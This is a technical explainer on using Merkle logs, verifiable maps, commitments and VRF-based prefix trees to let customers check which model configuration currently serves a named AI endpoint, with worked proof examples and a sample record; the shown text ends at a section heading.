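# Verifiable maps and key transparency for looking up the live configuration of an AI endpoint

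## What a Merkle log proves and what it leaves open

A verifiable map is a table of labels and values where every answer comes with a short proof that anyone can check. Its best-known use is key transparency, a family of systems for encrypted messaging. A messaging provider runs the directory where users look up each other's public keys, and key transparency lets them check that the provider gives everyone the same key for the same person. Companies that serve AI models run a similar directory, which maps each name that customers send requests to onto whatever currently answers under that name. A customer may want to look up what is running behind a name right now and get a proof with the answer.

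An *endpoint* is the address or model name to which a user sends requests. Its *serving configuration* is everything that determines how it answers: the weights (the numbers a model has learned), the numeric precision, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the filters and the serving code. The name does not determine the configuration. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training the DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend hardware, makes this a design rule. A served model name, an IP address and a port identify where requests go, while a manifest file beside the weights identifies the model, so engineers can run several versions under one name. A customer who knows only the name therefore cannot tell which version answered. *Silent Updates* (2026) deals with the lack of disclosure about AI services after release. Its questions for hosting providers include whether they expose the underlying model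 version, whether they disclose the quantization format (the reduced precision at which they store the weights), and whether they offer deployment identifiers that never change and keep past deployment records where customers can reach them.

A provider that wanted to do well on those questions could record every change in public. The example from here on is an invented provider with 5,000 endpoint labels and 200 configuration changes a day. For each change, it adds an entry such as "`chat` runs configuration B" to a list. It keeps the list in a form it cannot quietly edit later, usually a Merkle log.

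### Hashes, signatures and a tree of seven entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who holds a document's hash can later recognise that exact document. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

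A Merkle tree uses hashes to summarise a whole list. The provider hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates, give the exact rule. The hash of an entry `d` is `HASH(0x00 || d)`, where `||` means joining two strings, and the hash of an inner node is `HASH(0x01 || left || right)`. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as an entry. When a list of n entries splits in two, the left part takes the largest power of two that is smaller than n. With seven entries in the invented provider's log, the tree looks like this:

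```
                    root
                 /        \
            h0123          h456
            /   \          /  \
         h01     h23    h45    h6
        /  \    /  \    /  \    |
       h0  h1  h2  h3  h4  h5   |
       |   |   |   |   |   |    |
       0   1   2   3   4   5    6

   0  chat   runs A        4  search runs R
   1  search runs P        5  chat   runs C
   2  chat   runs B        6  code   runs S
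   3  code   runs Q
```

The provider signs a statement, called a *checkpoint*, that the log has seven entries and this root. *Verifiable data structures*, from Transparency.dev (a community of developers who build these logs), explains that the signature protects the root on its way to the user. It also makes misbehaviour undeniable, because the provider cannot later disown a root it signed.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 2, the proof is the three hashes `h3`, `h01` and `h456`. The user hashes the entry to get `h2`, combines it with `h3` to get `h23`, combines `h01` with `h23` to get `h0123`, and combines `h0123` with `h456`. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 2 is in the log. The proof grows very slowly with the log. After a year, the invented provider's log holds 73,000 entries, and an inclusion proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544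 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose a user kept the checkpoint from when the log had four entries and its root was `h0123`. The provider now sends `h456`, and the user hashes the two together. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the old log had three entries, the user needs four hashes (`h2`, `h3`, `h01` and `h456`), because the old root is not a node of the new tree. Under the specification, a proof for a new log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

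Three kinds of outside party check a log. A *monitor* reads the entries and judges whether they are right. An *auditor* checks that the provider has updated the structure only according to its rules. A *witness* signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one that witness saw. This makes it hard for the provider to maintain a *split view*, in which different people see different logs.

### An old entry that passes every check

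Now a customer asks what is running at `chat`. The provider returns entry 2, "`chat` runs B", with the seven-entry checkpoint and the three hashes. The checkpoint's signature is valid, and the inclusion proof produces the right root. A consistency proof links the checkpoint to the older one the customer kept, and the witnesses' signatures are also valid, because the provider has shown everybody the same log.

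The answer is still wrong, because entry 5 moved `chat` to configuration C. One of the hashes the customer used, `h456`, covers entry 5, but nobody can read an entry out of a hash. The provider has forged nothing and may not have meant any harm, since a forgotten cache that still held last week's reply would produce the same result.

The customer cannot establish that B is current by checking its position or date, or by requesting every entry about `chat`. The proof shows that B is at position 2 in a log of 7 entries, but any of the four later entries might concern `chat`. A date in the entry shows when the provider recorded B, but an entry from March could still be current if the provider had not changed `chat` since. If the customer asked for all entries about `chat`, the provider could return entries 0 and 2 with valid proofs, and the customer would see no sign that entry 5 exists. Transparency.dev's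 *Transparency Logs* explains that a log cannot prove it has returned every entry matching a condition, even if its operator runs a search service, so a verifier has to download and inspect every entry at least once. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* (2025), which documents a prototype for searching logs with proofs, describes a painful choice between processing the entire log and trusting an index whose operator might omit entries.

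A customer can confirm that C is the last entry for `chat` by downloading all seven entries, rebuilding the tree and checking that its root matches the signed one. The root depends on every entry, so a match shows that nothing is missing. For the invented provider, this means going through 73,000 entries after a year to find the 15 or so that concern an average endpoint. At a kilobyte an entry, that is 73 megabytes. A research group acting as a monitor could easily download that once and then add 200 new entries a day, but a phone app won't do so before sending its first request. The log therefore determines which entry is the latest for an endpoint, but it doesn't provide a short proof.

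This weakness also exists outside AI. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (December 2025), Valsorda presents a small directory of public keys for the encryption tool age. Users set their key through an emailed link, the server appends an entry to a log, and each lookup returns the key with an inclusion proof. Valsorda closes with two remaining limitations. A monitor needs to download the whole log, and a client cannot learn from an inclusion proof whether a newer key for the same address appears later in the log. The server could therefore keep giving out a stolen key, with a valid proof, after its owner had replaced it. The log still restricts the operator. Clients accept only logged keys, and a command-line option lists every key the operator has ever logged for an address, so a substitution leaves a permanent trace. Similarly, the invented provider can pass off B as the configuration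 of `chat`, but a configuration it never logged for `chat` would fail the check.

Logs work well elsewhere without solving this problem because many of them record facts that do not change. Google's checksum database for the Go programming language records a hash for each version of each software module, and a verifier checks that no version has two different hashes. Entries in that database stay true, so a client needs only a proof that an entry exists. An endpoint's configuration, however, can change whenever the provider chooses. Valsorda points out that even the Go database has the same problem when a client wants to know which versions of a module exist, because it cannot efficiently prove that a list of versions is complete.

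### Logs, maps and maps computed from logs

*Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu, Bhupatiraju et al., 2019) traces the problem to the order of the entries in the tree. In a tree ordered by time, a proof that no entry has been removed grows logarithmically with the size of the log, while a proof that someone has seen every value for a label grows linearly. In a tree ordered by label, the first proof grows linearly and the second logarithmically. Keeping both trees doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to prove that they contain the same entries.

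They also built a structure that keeps both proofs short, using much heavier cryptography. For a label with 32 values in a dictionary of a million entries, the lookup proof is 94 KiB and takes 2.5 seconds to verify. Adding an entry takes a few seconds, and a dictionary of 2²⁰ entries needs hundreds of gibibytes of memory, so they call it not yet practical. Some of these limits would matter little to the invented provider, which makes a change about every seven minutes and would need some 14 years to fill such a dictionary. The larger obstacle is probably the trusted setup, a ceremony that generates public parameters from a secret number that nobody may keep. Customers would have to trust that nobody kept it, although the system is meant to spare them that kind of trust.

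Most practical designs stay with ordinary hashes and put a verifiable map next to the log. The map is usually a prefix tree, in which a label's hash determines its position. Google's *Verifiable Data Structures* (2021 edition) compares a log, a map on its own, and a *log-derived map*, which is computed from a log's entries by a fixed rule. Most of its comparison follows, with "label" in place of the original's "key".

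| Operation | Log | Map | Log-derived map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that a value is included | Yes, efficiently | Yes, efficiently | Yes, efficiently |
| Prove that a value is absent | Impractical | Yes, efficiently | Yes, efficiently |
| Retrieve a provable value for a label | Impractical | Yes, efficiently | Yes, efficiently |
| **Retrieve a provable current value for a label** | **Impractical** | **No** | **Yes, efficiently** |
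| Prove that the structure is append-only | Yes, efficiently | No | Yes, efficiently, but a full audit for complete correct operation |
| Prove that the operator has kept to the rules | Yes, efficiently | No | Yes, by full audit |
| Make split views detectable | Yes, efficiently | No | Yes, efficiently |

"Efficiently" means an ordinary client can and should do the check itself. "Full audit" means downloading the entire dataset, which Google expects a few dedicated auditors to do.

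The plain map gets a "No" because a map checkpoint covers only one state of the table, and nothing ties that state to the one before. Within a single state, `chat` has one value, which a short proof can confirm. But the provider could publish a map with `chat` at C at eleven o'clock and another with `chat` back at B at noon, and the noon proof for B would be valid. A log may only grow by appending, which a client can check with a few hundred bytes. Transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps* observes that a table whose values change has no such rule until somebody defines one. Even for the simple rule that nobody may alter or remove an existing value, the straightforward way to check is to download both states in full and compare them.

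In a log-derived map, a rule determines each label's value from the log. For the invented provider, that value could be the configuration in the label's latest log entry. Each map checkpoint identifies the log checkpoint from which the provider computed it, so anyone who replays the log up to that point should get the same map root. The customer then looks up `chat` in the map and receives C and a short proof, without reading any other entries.

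The table's "Yes, efficiently" beside the current value describes only the customer's share of the work. If the provider breaks its own rule and computes a map with B for `chat`, the proof for B will still verify, and only someone who replays the log will notice. The customer relies on an auditor having replayed it, and on hearing about any mismatch between the roots.

### Three things that "current" can mean

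The table uses "current" to mean only the newest value in the log as of one checkpoint. A customer who asks what is running at `chat` wants to know more than that. "Current" covers three claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

**C is the newest entry in the record.** This is the claim that fails when the provider answers with B. It requires a short proof that the log has no later entry for `chat`. Prefix trees, proofs about version numbers, and maps that outsiders can recompute from the log are used to provide that proof.

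A Merkle log does not prove that the checkpoint a customer receives is recent. Suppose the provider shows the customer the checkpoint from the day when the log had only four entries. B is the newest entry for `chat` in that log, and a customer who downloads all four entries will confirm it. In the monitoring mode of Valsorda's first version, an operator could have hidden new entries from a monitor in this way, by serving an old checkpoint. Valsorda later proposed a fix of about 15 lines that reads the time on the witnesses' signatures. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, such a signature means that, as of the given time, the largest consistent log the witness has seen has this root.

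Timestamps let a client limit how old a checkpoint can be, but the limit can rarely be short. Valsorda's server issues a new checkpoint only once a day when no entries arrive, to reduce the load on witnesses, so a client that rejected anything older than an hour would reject honest answers. The client has to accept checkpoints up to a day old, and a dishonest operator can exploit that allowance. Certificate logs have a similar one. Laurie and colleagues calculate that someone can use a wrongly issued certificate for up to twice the log's maximum merge delay (the time within which the log must add an entry it has accepted) before auditors can see it. With a 24-hour delay, that is two days, during which the invented provider would make 400 changes. The *staleness bound* is the longest time for which an answer that passes every check can already be out of date. Timestamps, regular checkpoints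 and witnesses help keep it low.

A Merkle log does not prove that the recorded configuration is the one running on the machine that answers. An entry is a claim by the provider, and "Lies can also be recorded in logs," as Transparency.dev puts it. The usual remedy is a monitor who can recognise a false entry, as a website's owner can recognise a certificate they never requested. No outsider can do this for the `chat` endpoint. A monitor can see that configuration C appeared in the log on Tuesday, but cannot see which weights the provider's servers have loaded.

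Evidence of which files a server is running has to come from the server itself, through *remote attestation*, a signed statement by the hardware about which software it has started. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) shows how to extend this evidence to the weights, which are far too large to put inside the attested software. The attested software image contains the expected model revision and file hashes. At startup, a loader checks the weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) and the configuration files against those hashes, and the serving program can load the model only if they match. A customer who trusts the hardware and has inspected the loader can then conclude which files that machine is running. To verify a request to `chat`, the customer also has to know that the request went to that machine and that its files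 are the ones named in the newest entry for `chat`.

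## Deciding what the map records: endpoint names and configurations

The builder of a verifiable map must decide what a label is and what its value contains. Requests for one model name can reach several systems on the same day, and much of what shapes an answer is not in the weights. The simplest design, which uses the model name from the request as the label and a hash of the weights as the value, would therefore mislead customers.

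### Names that stay while the model changes

Names in the version-control system Git differ in how fixed they are. A branch name moves to newer commits by design, a tag stays on one commit only by convention, and a commit hash always refers to the same content because Git computes it from that content. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, ask how the names of hosted AI systems compare. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that a name i leads to in a context c, which can include the time, user, region, account tier and request path. A name is stable over a set of contexts if r(i; c) is the same in all of them.

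OpenAI attaches a field called `system_fingerprint` to its responses, which Ristea and Mavroudis consider the most fine-grained identifier now available. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they found that none of the names, including dated snapshots, was stable enough. A new fingerprint is only weak evidence that the answers changed, since OpenAI decides what goes into it. But a new fingerprint under a dated name does suggest that parts of the configuration can change while the name stays the same.

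In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then rolled it back within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so users could not tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier did not know whether their findings still held.

*Silent Updates* measures how much of this providers disclose. Its scorecard has 29 questions in seven groups, from version names to safety evaluations, plus four for companies that host other developers' models. One rater answered them for nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The nine scored between 8 (Meta) and 23 (OpenAI) out of 37. These are the results that matter most for a lookup:

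| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias now leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9, in part |
| Discloses which snapshot runs behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders match an API answer to a safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

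A zero means that the rater found nothing public, though the provider may still do it internally. A co-author audited the evidence but did not score the providers a second time, so each score is one person's judgment. A map would fill the third row. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases in nineteen months under the unchanged name `deepseek-chat`. Among the hosts, Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old deployments callable, so an evaluator who recorded the hash can return to the same files.

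Inside a company, the record is easier to produce. Under the scheme in *SLAI T-Rex*, the launch procedure reads the manifest stored beside the weights and writes a second one for the deployment, listing a deployment identifier, the training run, the path to the weights, the served name and the endpoint's address. The engineers also grade each link in the chain, ranking links read directly from a manifest above those guessed from matching file paths. The example provider could likewise generate its map records when a server starts, instead of asking someone to fill them in afterwards. It would need to add fields for the system prompt, the filters and the sampling settings, which are not among those listed.

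### Choosing the label

Before querying the map, a customer has to work out the label from the request they are about to send. This suggests putting the parts of the context that the customer chooses in the label and the parts that the provider chooses in the value.

Customers choose the model name, so `chat` and the dated snapshot `chat-2026-10-01` each get a label. The invented provider puts the full configuration under both. Pointing `chat` to the snapshot's label would save entries when several aliases lead to one snapshot, but customers would then need to look up both labels against the same checkpoint. Otherwise, they could combine an alias from this morning with a snapshot record from last week and get a configuration that never ran. The snapshot also needs version numbers, because the fingerprint data showed changes under dated names too.

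Customers sometimes choose a region, so a regional endpoint gets its own label, such as `chat@eu`. The value for a global endpoint has to cover every configuration that might answer. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026), which surveyed the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems as of 29 April 2026, reports that Google's documentation warns against its global endpoint when the place of processing matters, because the user cannot control which region handles a request. OpenAI may also downgrade some Priority requests to Standard when traffic rises too quickly. If the two service tiers ran different configurations, a record for Priority alone would not cover the downgraded requests.

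Labels for individual customers, unlike the others, could let the provider run a cheaper model for one customer without giving any two people different answers to the same question. If every pair of customer and model had a separate label, each customer would receive a valid proof for their own label, and nobody else would ever look at it. Each public endpoint should therefore have one label that everybody shares. A customer gets a private label only for a private endpoint, under a name that the customer sends in the request. The invented provider's 5,000 labels include both regional and private ones.

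### One spelling, one place in the map

The hashes of `chat` and `Chat` are unrelated, so a prefix tree stores the two names in unrelated places. If the map accepts both spellings, the provider can store configuration C under `chat` and B under `Chat`. A researcher who monitors `chat` then finds C, while a customer whose settings file says `Chat` receives B. Both proofs lead to the same root, and the witnesses have signed a single checkpoint, so comparing checkpoints would not reveal the difference.

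Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation of an open-source package for verifiable logs, describes ambiguous names as a way to create a split view without maintaining two irreconcilable roots. It recommends a *canonical form* that gives each subject one valid spelling, and so one place in the map, and that is specified precisely enough for every client to implement it identically. Ambiguous names are less of a problem in logs, because a monitor that holds all the entries can search for variants. A map checkpoint doesn't list the labels, so a monitor has to know the exact label in advance.

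For the invented provider, a label consists of lower-case ASCII letters, digits, dots and hyphens, followed by `@` and a region if the endpoint is regional. A label without a region means the global endpoint, and `chat@global` is invalid because it would be a second spelling of `chat`. Clients reject invalid labels rather than repair them, because programs differ in how they lower-case non-ASCII letters, and a Cyrillic "а" looks exactly like a Latin one.

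Valsorda's keyserver trims spaces from email addresses and lower-cases them, since users are unlikely to monitor every variation of their own address. It does this before sending the login link, so nobody can use a variant spelling to take over someone else's entry. The order matters for endpoints too, because if the provider's router distinguishes `Chat` from `chat` while the map does not, requests for `Chat` could reach a model that has no record.

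One change can also concern several labels. Trillian gives the example of a certificate for `*.foo.example.co.uk`, whose subjects might include that domain and each of its parents. Anyone relying on the certificate has to check that the map lists it under all of them, or an owner who watches only `example.co.uk` will not find it. A new safety filter on forty endpoints raises the same problem. The invented provider avoids it by writing one entry per label, so the filter uses up forty of that day's 200 changes.

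### Why a hash of the weights is not enough

For each token (a piece of text, often a word) it generates, a language model scores every candidate, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities. The software can adjust the scores first. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that such adjustments can produce any distribution that gives no probability to tokens the model rules out. The operator adds ln(Q/P) to each token's score, where P is the model's probability for that token and Q is the one the operator wants. If the model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2, adding ln(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, to the score of "yes" and +1.39 to that of "no" swaps the two probabilities without changing the model's weights or their hash.

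Camargo shows that covert steering is possible but does not claim that any large provider does it. The possibility is reason enough for the record to cover steering, because a customer who sees an unchanged weights hash would otherwise conclude that the model's behavior is unchanged too.

Camargo proposes a deployment manifest of six hashes, which cover the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval setup (the sources from which the system fetches text to add to the prompt), interventions in the model's internal activations, the rules that adjust scores, and the sampler. For attestation, Camargo adds a hash of the serving code and a time.

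A longer list comes from Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for attaching proofs to individual API responses. Song defines a model configuration as

```
M = (W, dtype, graph, Tok, Pre, Render, Inject, Sample, K_prf,
     MaskCompile, Stop, Cost, Tol, Caps)
```

`W` is the weights exactly as the servers hold them, after any quantization, and `dtype` gives their number formats. `graph` is the sequence of operations. `Tok` is the tokenizer, `Pre` is the preparation of inputs, `Render` is the set of templates that turn a conversation into model input, and `Inject` is the hidden text that the provider adds. `Sample` is the rule for picking the next token, and `K_prf` is the secret key used to generate its randomness. `MaskCompile` turns an output format requested by the customer into limits on which token can come next, and `Stop` contains the rules for ending an answer. The last three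 (a cost table, rounding tolerances and a capability matrix) mostly serve the proof system, and a lookup record can omit them.

The two lists complement each other. Song's has no separate entry for retrieval or activation steering, and it leaves external classifiers, which include many filters, to a separate commitment. Camargo's manifest lacks the tokenizer, the templates and the stop rules. Neither list includes the hardware. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording it, along with the version of the serving engine, the digest of its software container and the GPU driver, because the same high-level settings can run through different low-level routines on different machines.

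Details such as inference software and quantization can affect an endpoint's output. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that samples an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts and compares the distributions over time. In controlled tests, it detected changes in both of these as well as changes of model.

### An example record

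The invented provider's record for `chat` after the move to configuration C could look like this, with invented digests cut short:

```
{
  "label": "chat",
  "schema": 1,
  "starts": "2026-10-06T14:00:00Z",
  "variants": [
    {
      "code": "sha256:51d0...",
      "filters": "commit:e27a...",
      "format": "fp8",
      "hardware": ["H100"],
      "prompt": "commit:0b94...",
      "retrieval": null,
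      "sampling": {"temperature": "0.7", "top_p": "0.95"},
      "share": 1000,
      "snapshot": "chat-2026-10-01",
      "steering": null,
      "template": "sha256:c3f8...",
      "tokenizer": "sha256:88ae...",
      "weights": "sha256:7be1..."
    }
  ],
  "version": 3
}
```

The version is 3 because `chat` ran A and B before C. `starts` is the provider's claim about when C began serving. `weights` is the hash of a list of every weight file and its hash, and `code` is the digest of the container image, which holds the serving engine, including its stop rules and format handling. `steering` covers both activation steering and score adjustments. The provider sets `steering` and `retrieval` to `null` to state that it uses neither, because a missing field could also mean that the provider had not disclosed its use.

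Everyone has to hash the same bytes. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, hashes compact JSON with sorted field names, which removes differences in spacing and field order while keeping types and list order. The example also sorts its fields by name, and it stores sampling values as text because programs may print the same number as 0.7 or 0.70. In compact form, with full digests, the record takes about 750 bytes.

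If a model's weights are secret, the digest can only be used to check whether two records refer to the same files. An evaluator can cite the label, version and record hash in a report, and a reader can check months later whether `chat` still has that record. If the weights are openly published, a customer can also compare the digest with the developer's files, but only if the provider serves those files unaltered. A provider that quantizes them first should also record the digest of the original files.

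The version number also lets a customer check whether the record changed during a request. In one experiment, *DFAH-Bench* matched the server's model inventory to fixed digests before and after each turn, but could not determine which weights had served an individual request, because the requests used names that can be reassigned to different weights. A customer who looks up `chat` before and after a request and finds version 3 both times knows that the provider recorded no change in between. The version number does not show whether the servers followed the record, which is a matter for attestation.

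Some details change too fast for any record to capture. *Inference for Reasoning Models* notes that an exact replay may require the order in which requests arrived, how the engine batched them and what its cache held. These factors cause small numerical differences that a fixed seed does not control, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Two requests under the same record can therefore get different answers even when the provider is serving the recorded configuration.

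### Rollouts need several configurations in one value

Providers often move traffic to a new model in steps. A record with a single configuration would be false for some requests during the change, so `variants` is a list and each item has a share in thousandths. Suppose the provider later starts to replace C with a new configuration, D. Version 4 of the record lists C with 950 and D with 50, version 5 might give each 500, and a final version lists D alone. Any monitor can check that the shares add up to 1,000.

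A record can also list both configurations during an abrupt switch, which still takes minutes because servers have to restart. If the provider publishes that record before the first server changes, and one with only D after the last has finished, the record in force covers the running system throughout the switch. This takes two entries instead of one. A fallback model, which answers only when the main one is down, also belongs in the list, with a share of 0.

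During a rollout, the customer learns only that either C or D answered, and cannot check the traffic shares from their own requests. If the provider assigns each request at random, every customer sometimes gets D, but if it assigns by account, the same five per cent of customers get D every time, and the provider could choose which ones. An `assignment` field, with the value `request` or `account`, would at least record the method. To find out which configuration gave a particular answer, the customer needs a statement with the response. Schmalbach proposes a "route receipt" for this, with optional fields for the requested and resolved models, and found no surveyed platform that offers a portable receipt for the full route.

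### Hiding prompts and filters

Providers often treat system prompts and filter rules as confidential. Publishing a plain hash of a prompt protects it only if nobody can guess the text. Someone who suspects that the prompt is an earlier, leaked version with a new date and a few different tools can generate and hash the variants. 1,000 possible dates, 100 tool lists and 10 model names give a million candidates, and a single graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes a second. A match reveals the exact prompt. Short settings are even easier to guess. Temperatures from 0 to 2 and top-p values from 0 to 1, both in steps of 0.01, allow 201 × 101 = 20,301 combinations.

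A *commitment* prevents this by mixing in a random string, the salt:

```
commitment = SHA-256(salt || prompt)
```

The provider generates a random salt with a fixed length of 32 bytes and keeps it secret. (Salts in password databases need not be secret.) An attacker who guesses the prompt correctly cannot confirm the guess without the salt. To show the prompt to an auditor, the provider hands over the prompt and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. The provider cannot substitute a different prompt later, because it would need a second input with the same hash.

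The provider also has to decide when to draw a new salt. Drawing one for every record would hide whether the prompt had changed, which customers want to know. The invented provider therefore repeats the commitment while the prompt stays the same and draws a new salt whenever the prompt changes, even if it returns to an earlier text. Outsiders can then see when the prompt changes, but not whether an old one has come back. Song similarly keeps prompts and the sampling key in a small commitment separate from the weights. A prompt change renews only that commitment, under a fresh salt, and the update events stay visible.

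An auditor who keeps the salt and the prompt can still leak them together, and anyone can then use the public commitment to confirm that the leak is genuine. Customers who never see the prompt learn only that it is fixed. The provider must also store each salt before it publishes the record. Valsorda makes the corresponding point about the keyserver, which logs only hashes of public keys, so losing an original key would look the same as refusing to hand it over.

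Plain hashes are safe for secret weights because nobody can guess the weights. But if a provider serves an openly published model under its own brand, anyone can identify it by hashing the published files in the usual number formats and comparing the results. A provider that wants to hide the model's identity could use a salted commitment instead, though customers may have reason to reject this, since the model's identity is one of the main things they would look up.

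### Hiding the names of endpoints

A label can be confidential as well. The name of an unreleased model can reveal a launch, and a private endpoint called `acme-chat` reveals that Acme is a customer. If the log and the map contain plain hashes of labels, an outsider can hash a list of company names and see which ones appear.

If labels were hidden with salts, the provider could give two customers different salts for the same label and so send them to different places in the map, as with `chat` and `Chat`. A *verifiable random function* (VRF) avoids this problem. It is a keyed hash that only the provider can compute, and each output comes with a proof that anyone can check with the provider's public key. Only one output per label passes the check, so every customer arrives at the same place. CONIKS, an early key-transparency design, uses a VRF to hide user names in its tree.

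In Valsorda's keyserver, an entry consists of the 64-byte VRF output for the email address and the 32-byte hash of the public key. The invented provider can use the same form for private endpoints, with a salted commitment to the whole record in place of the hash. The record has to be hidden along with the label because it contains the label, and its weights digest might match a public endpoint's. The customer receives the record and its salt with the lookup.

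The provider should apply the VRF to every label, including public ones. If it placed public labels by plain hash and private ones by VRF, the same name could have a value in both places. For public endpoints, it can publish the name, the VRF proof and the full record in the log so that monitors can still read them. Only the provider and the customer can judge a private entry.

A VRF stops an attacker from testing names offline, but they can still ask the provider's lookup service about one name after another. Valsorda accepts this for the keyserver, where a rate limit slows the guessing. For private endpoints, the provider can require a login before answering. The number and timing of hidden entries stay public, so a burst of new ones may suggest a coming launch.

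Anyone who saves the VRF output for `acme-chat`, such as a former Acme employee, can recognise every later entry for that endpoint and see when its configuration changes, though not what it contains. This matters little for a deleted user of the keyserver, because the server adds no further entries for that address. For an endpoint in use, the tracking can continue until Acme changes the name or the provider replaces its VRF key, which moves every label in the map to a new place.

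## Looking up one endpoint in a Merkle prefix tree

The provider needs a data structure that returns the record for one label with a short proof. The provider hashes the label's VRF output with SHA-256 and uses the resulting 256 bits, called the label's *path*, as directions from the root of a tree, left for 0 and right for 1. A customer who has checked the VRF proof for `chat` knows where in the tree the record for `chat` must be, and will reject a lookup proof that leads anywhere else.

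### A tree that is almost entirely empty

A tree with a leaf for every path has 2²⁵⁶ leaves, too many for any computer to store. In *Revocation Transparency*, Laurie and Kasper showed how to compute the root of such a tree without storing every leaf. Their tree lists revoked website certificates, with one leaf for every possible certificate, holding 1 if someone has revoked it and 0 otherwise. Almost every leaf is 0, so almost every node one level up has the same hash, H(0 || 0). Almost every node on the next level is the hash of two of those, and so on up the tree. Anyone can compute these default hashes once and reuse them, then compute only the nodes above occupied leaves individually. This is a *sparse Merkle tree*. For endpoints, an occupied leaf holds a commitment to the record instead of a 1.

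An inclusion proof in this tree consists of the siblings along the path, one for each level. *Optimizing sparse Merkle trees* reports that the naive version needs 256 hashes for a proof, or 8 kB, and 256 steps for an update. But the customer can compute the default hashes, so the provider can leave them out and send 256 bits that mark where they belong. Laurie and Kasper expect the number of remaining hashes to grow with the logarithm of the number of occupied leaves. With the invented provider's 5,000 labels, about 13 hashes remain, and the proof shrinks to roughly 450 bytes.

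Even in the naive version, 200 changes a day need only 51,200 hash steps, which take a fraction of a second. Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters (2016) report in *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* that a server whose cache is smaller than the data it authenticates can produce inclusion and absence proofs in under 4 milliseconds.

The customer still has to hash through 256 levels, nearly all of them beside empty branches. A *prefix tree* shortens this path by placing each leaf at the first point where no other label shares its branch. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the rule for adding a label. The provider follows the label's path down from the root. If the path reaches a missing child, the new leaf goes there. If it reaches another label's leaf, the provider adds inner nodes down to the first bit where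 the two paths differ. With 5,000 labels, a leaf sits about 14 levels down on average.

### Looking up `chat` by hand

Suppose that paths had only 4 bits and that the provider had only three endpoints. `chat` runs C and has the path 0010, `code` runs S and has the path 0001, and `search` runs R and has the path 1100. The prefix tree looks like this:

```
                  root
               0 /    \ 1
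                /      \
              n0      h_search   (1100, R)
           0 /  \ 1
            /    \
          n00   (missing)
       0 /   \ 1
        /     \
   h_code     h_chat
  (0001, S)  (0010, C)
```

`search` is the only label whose path starts with 1, so its leaf hangs directly below the root. The paths of `chat` and `code` share their first two bits and differ at the third. No path starts with 01, so `n0` has no right child.

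Under the draft's rules, the hash of a leaf is `H(0x01 || path || commitment)` and the hash of an inner node is `H(0x02 || left || right)`. A string of 32 zero bytes stands in for a missing child. To answer a lookup for `chat`, the provider sends record C with the salt that opens its commitment, the depth of the leaf (3) and the siblings on the way up, which are `h_code`, the zero string and `h_search`. The customer then computes:

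```
1.  h_chat = H(0x01 || 0010 || commit(C))
2.  n00    = H(0x02 || h_code || h_chat)
3.  n0     = H(0x02 || n00 || 000...0)
4.  root   = H(0x02 || n0 || h_search)
```

The path determines the order of the hashes in each step. Its third bit is 1, so `h_chat` goes on the right in step 2. The second and first bits are 0, so `n00` and `n0` go on the left in steps 3 and 4. If the result of step 4 equals the root in the checkpoint, this tree holds C for `chat`.

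Now a customer asks for `vision`, a label without a record, whose path is 0110. The path goes left at the root and then right, where `n0` has no child. The provider sends `n00` and `h_search`, and the customer computes:

```
1.  n0   = H(0x02 || n00 || 000...0)
2.  root = H(0x02 || n0 || h_search)
```

If the root matches, nothing exists under 01, so `vision` has no record. An absence proof can also end at another label's leaf. For example, the path of `audio` is 1010, which leads to the leaf of `search`. The provider then sends the path stored in that leaf, 1100, its commitment, `commit(R)`, and `n0`. The customer computes `h_search` from the path and commitment, hashes it with `n0` to get the root, and checks that 1100 begins with the same bit as 1010 but is a different path. If `audio` had a record, an inner node would separate the two labels. The customer learns that some label has the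 path 1100, but the VRF hides which one.

An absence proof is useful when a provider answers requests under a name that it has never recorded in the map. If a customer receives answers from `vision` and a valid proof that `vision` is absent from the map, they know the provider is running a model without a map entry. They can't convince anyone else of this unless the provider signs its answers.

An absence proof shows only that a label is not in the current tree. McMillion and Linker point out that removing a label leaves the same tree as if nobody had ever added it. If the invented provider deleted a retired endpoint's record, a later absence proof would look exactly like the proof for a name that never existed. The provider should instead replace the record with one that marks the endpoint as retired.

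### Why one root cannot support two records

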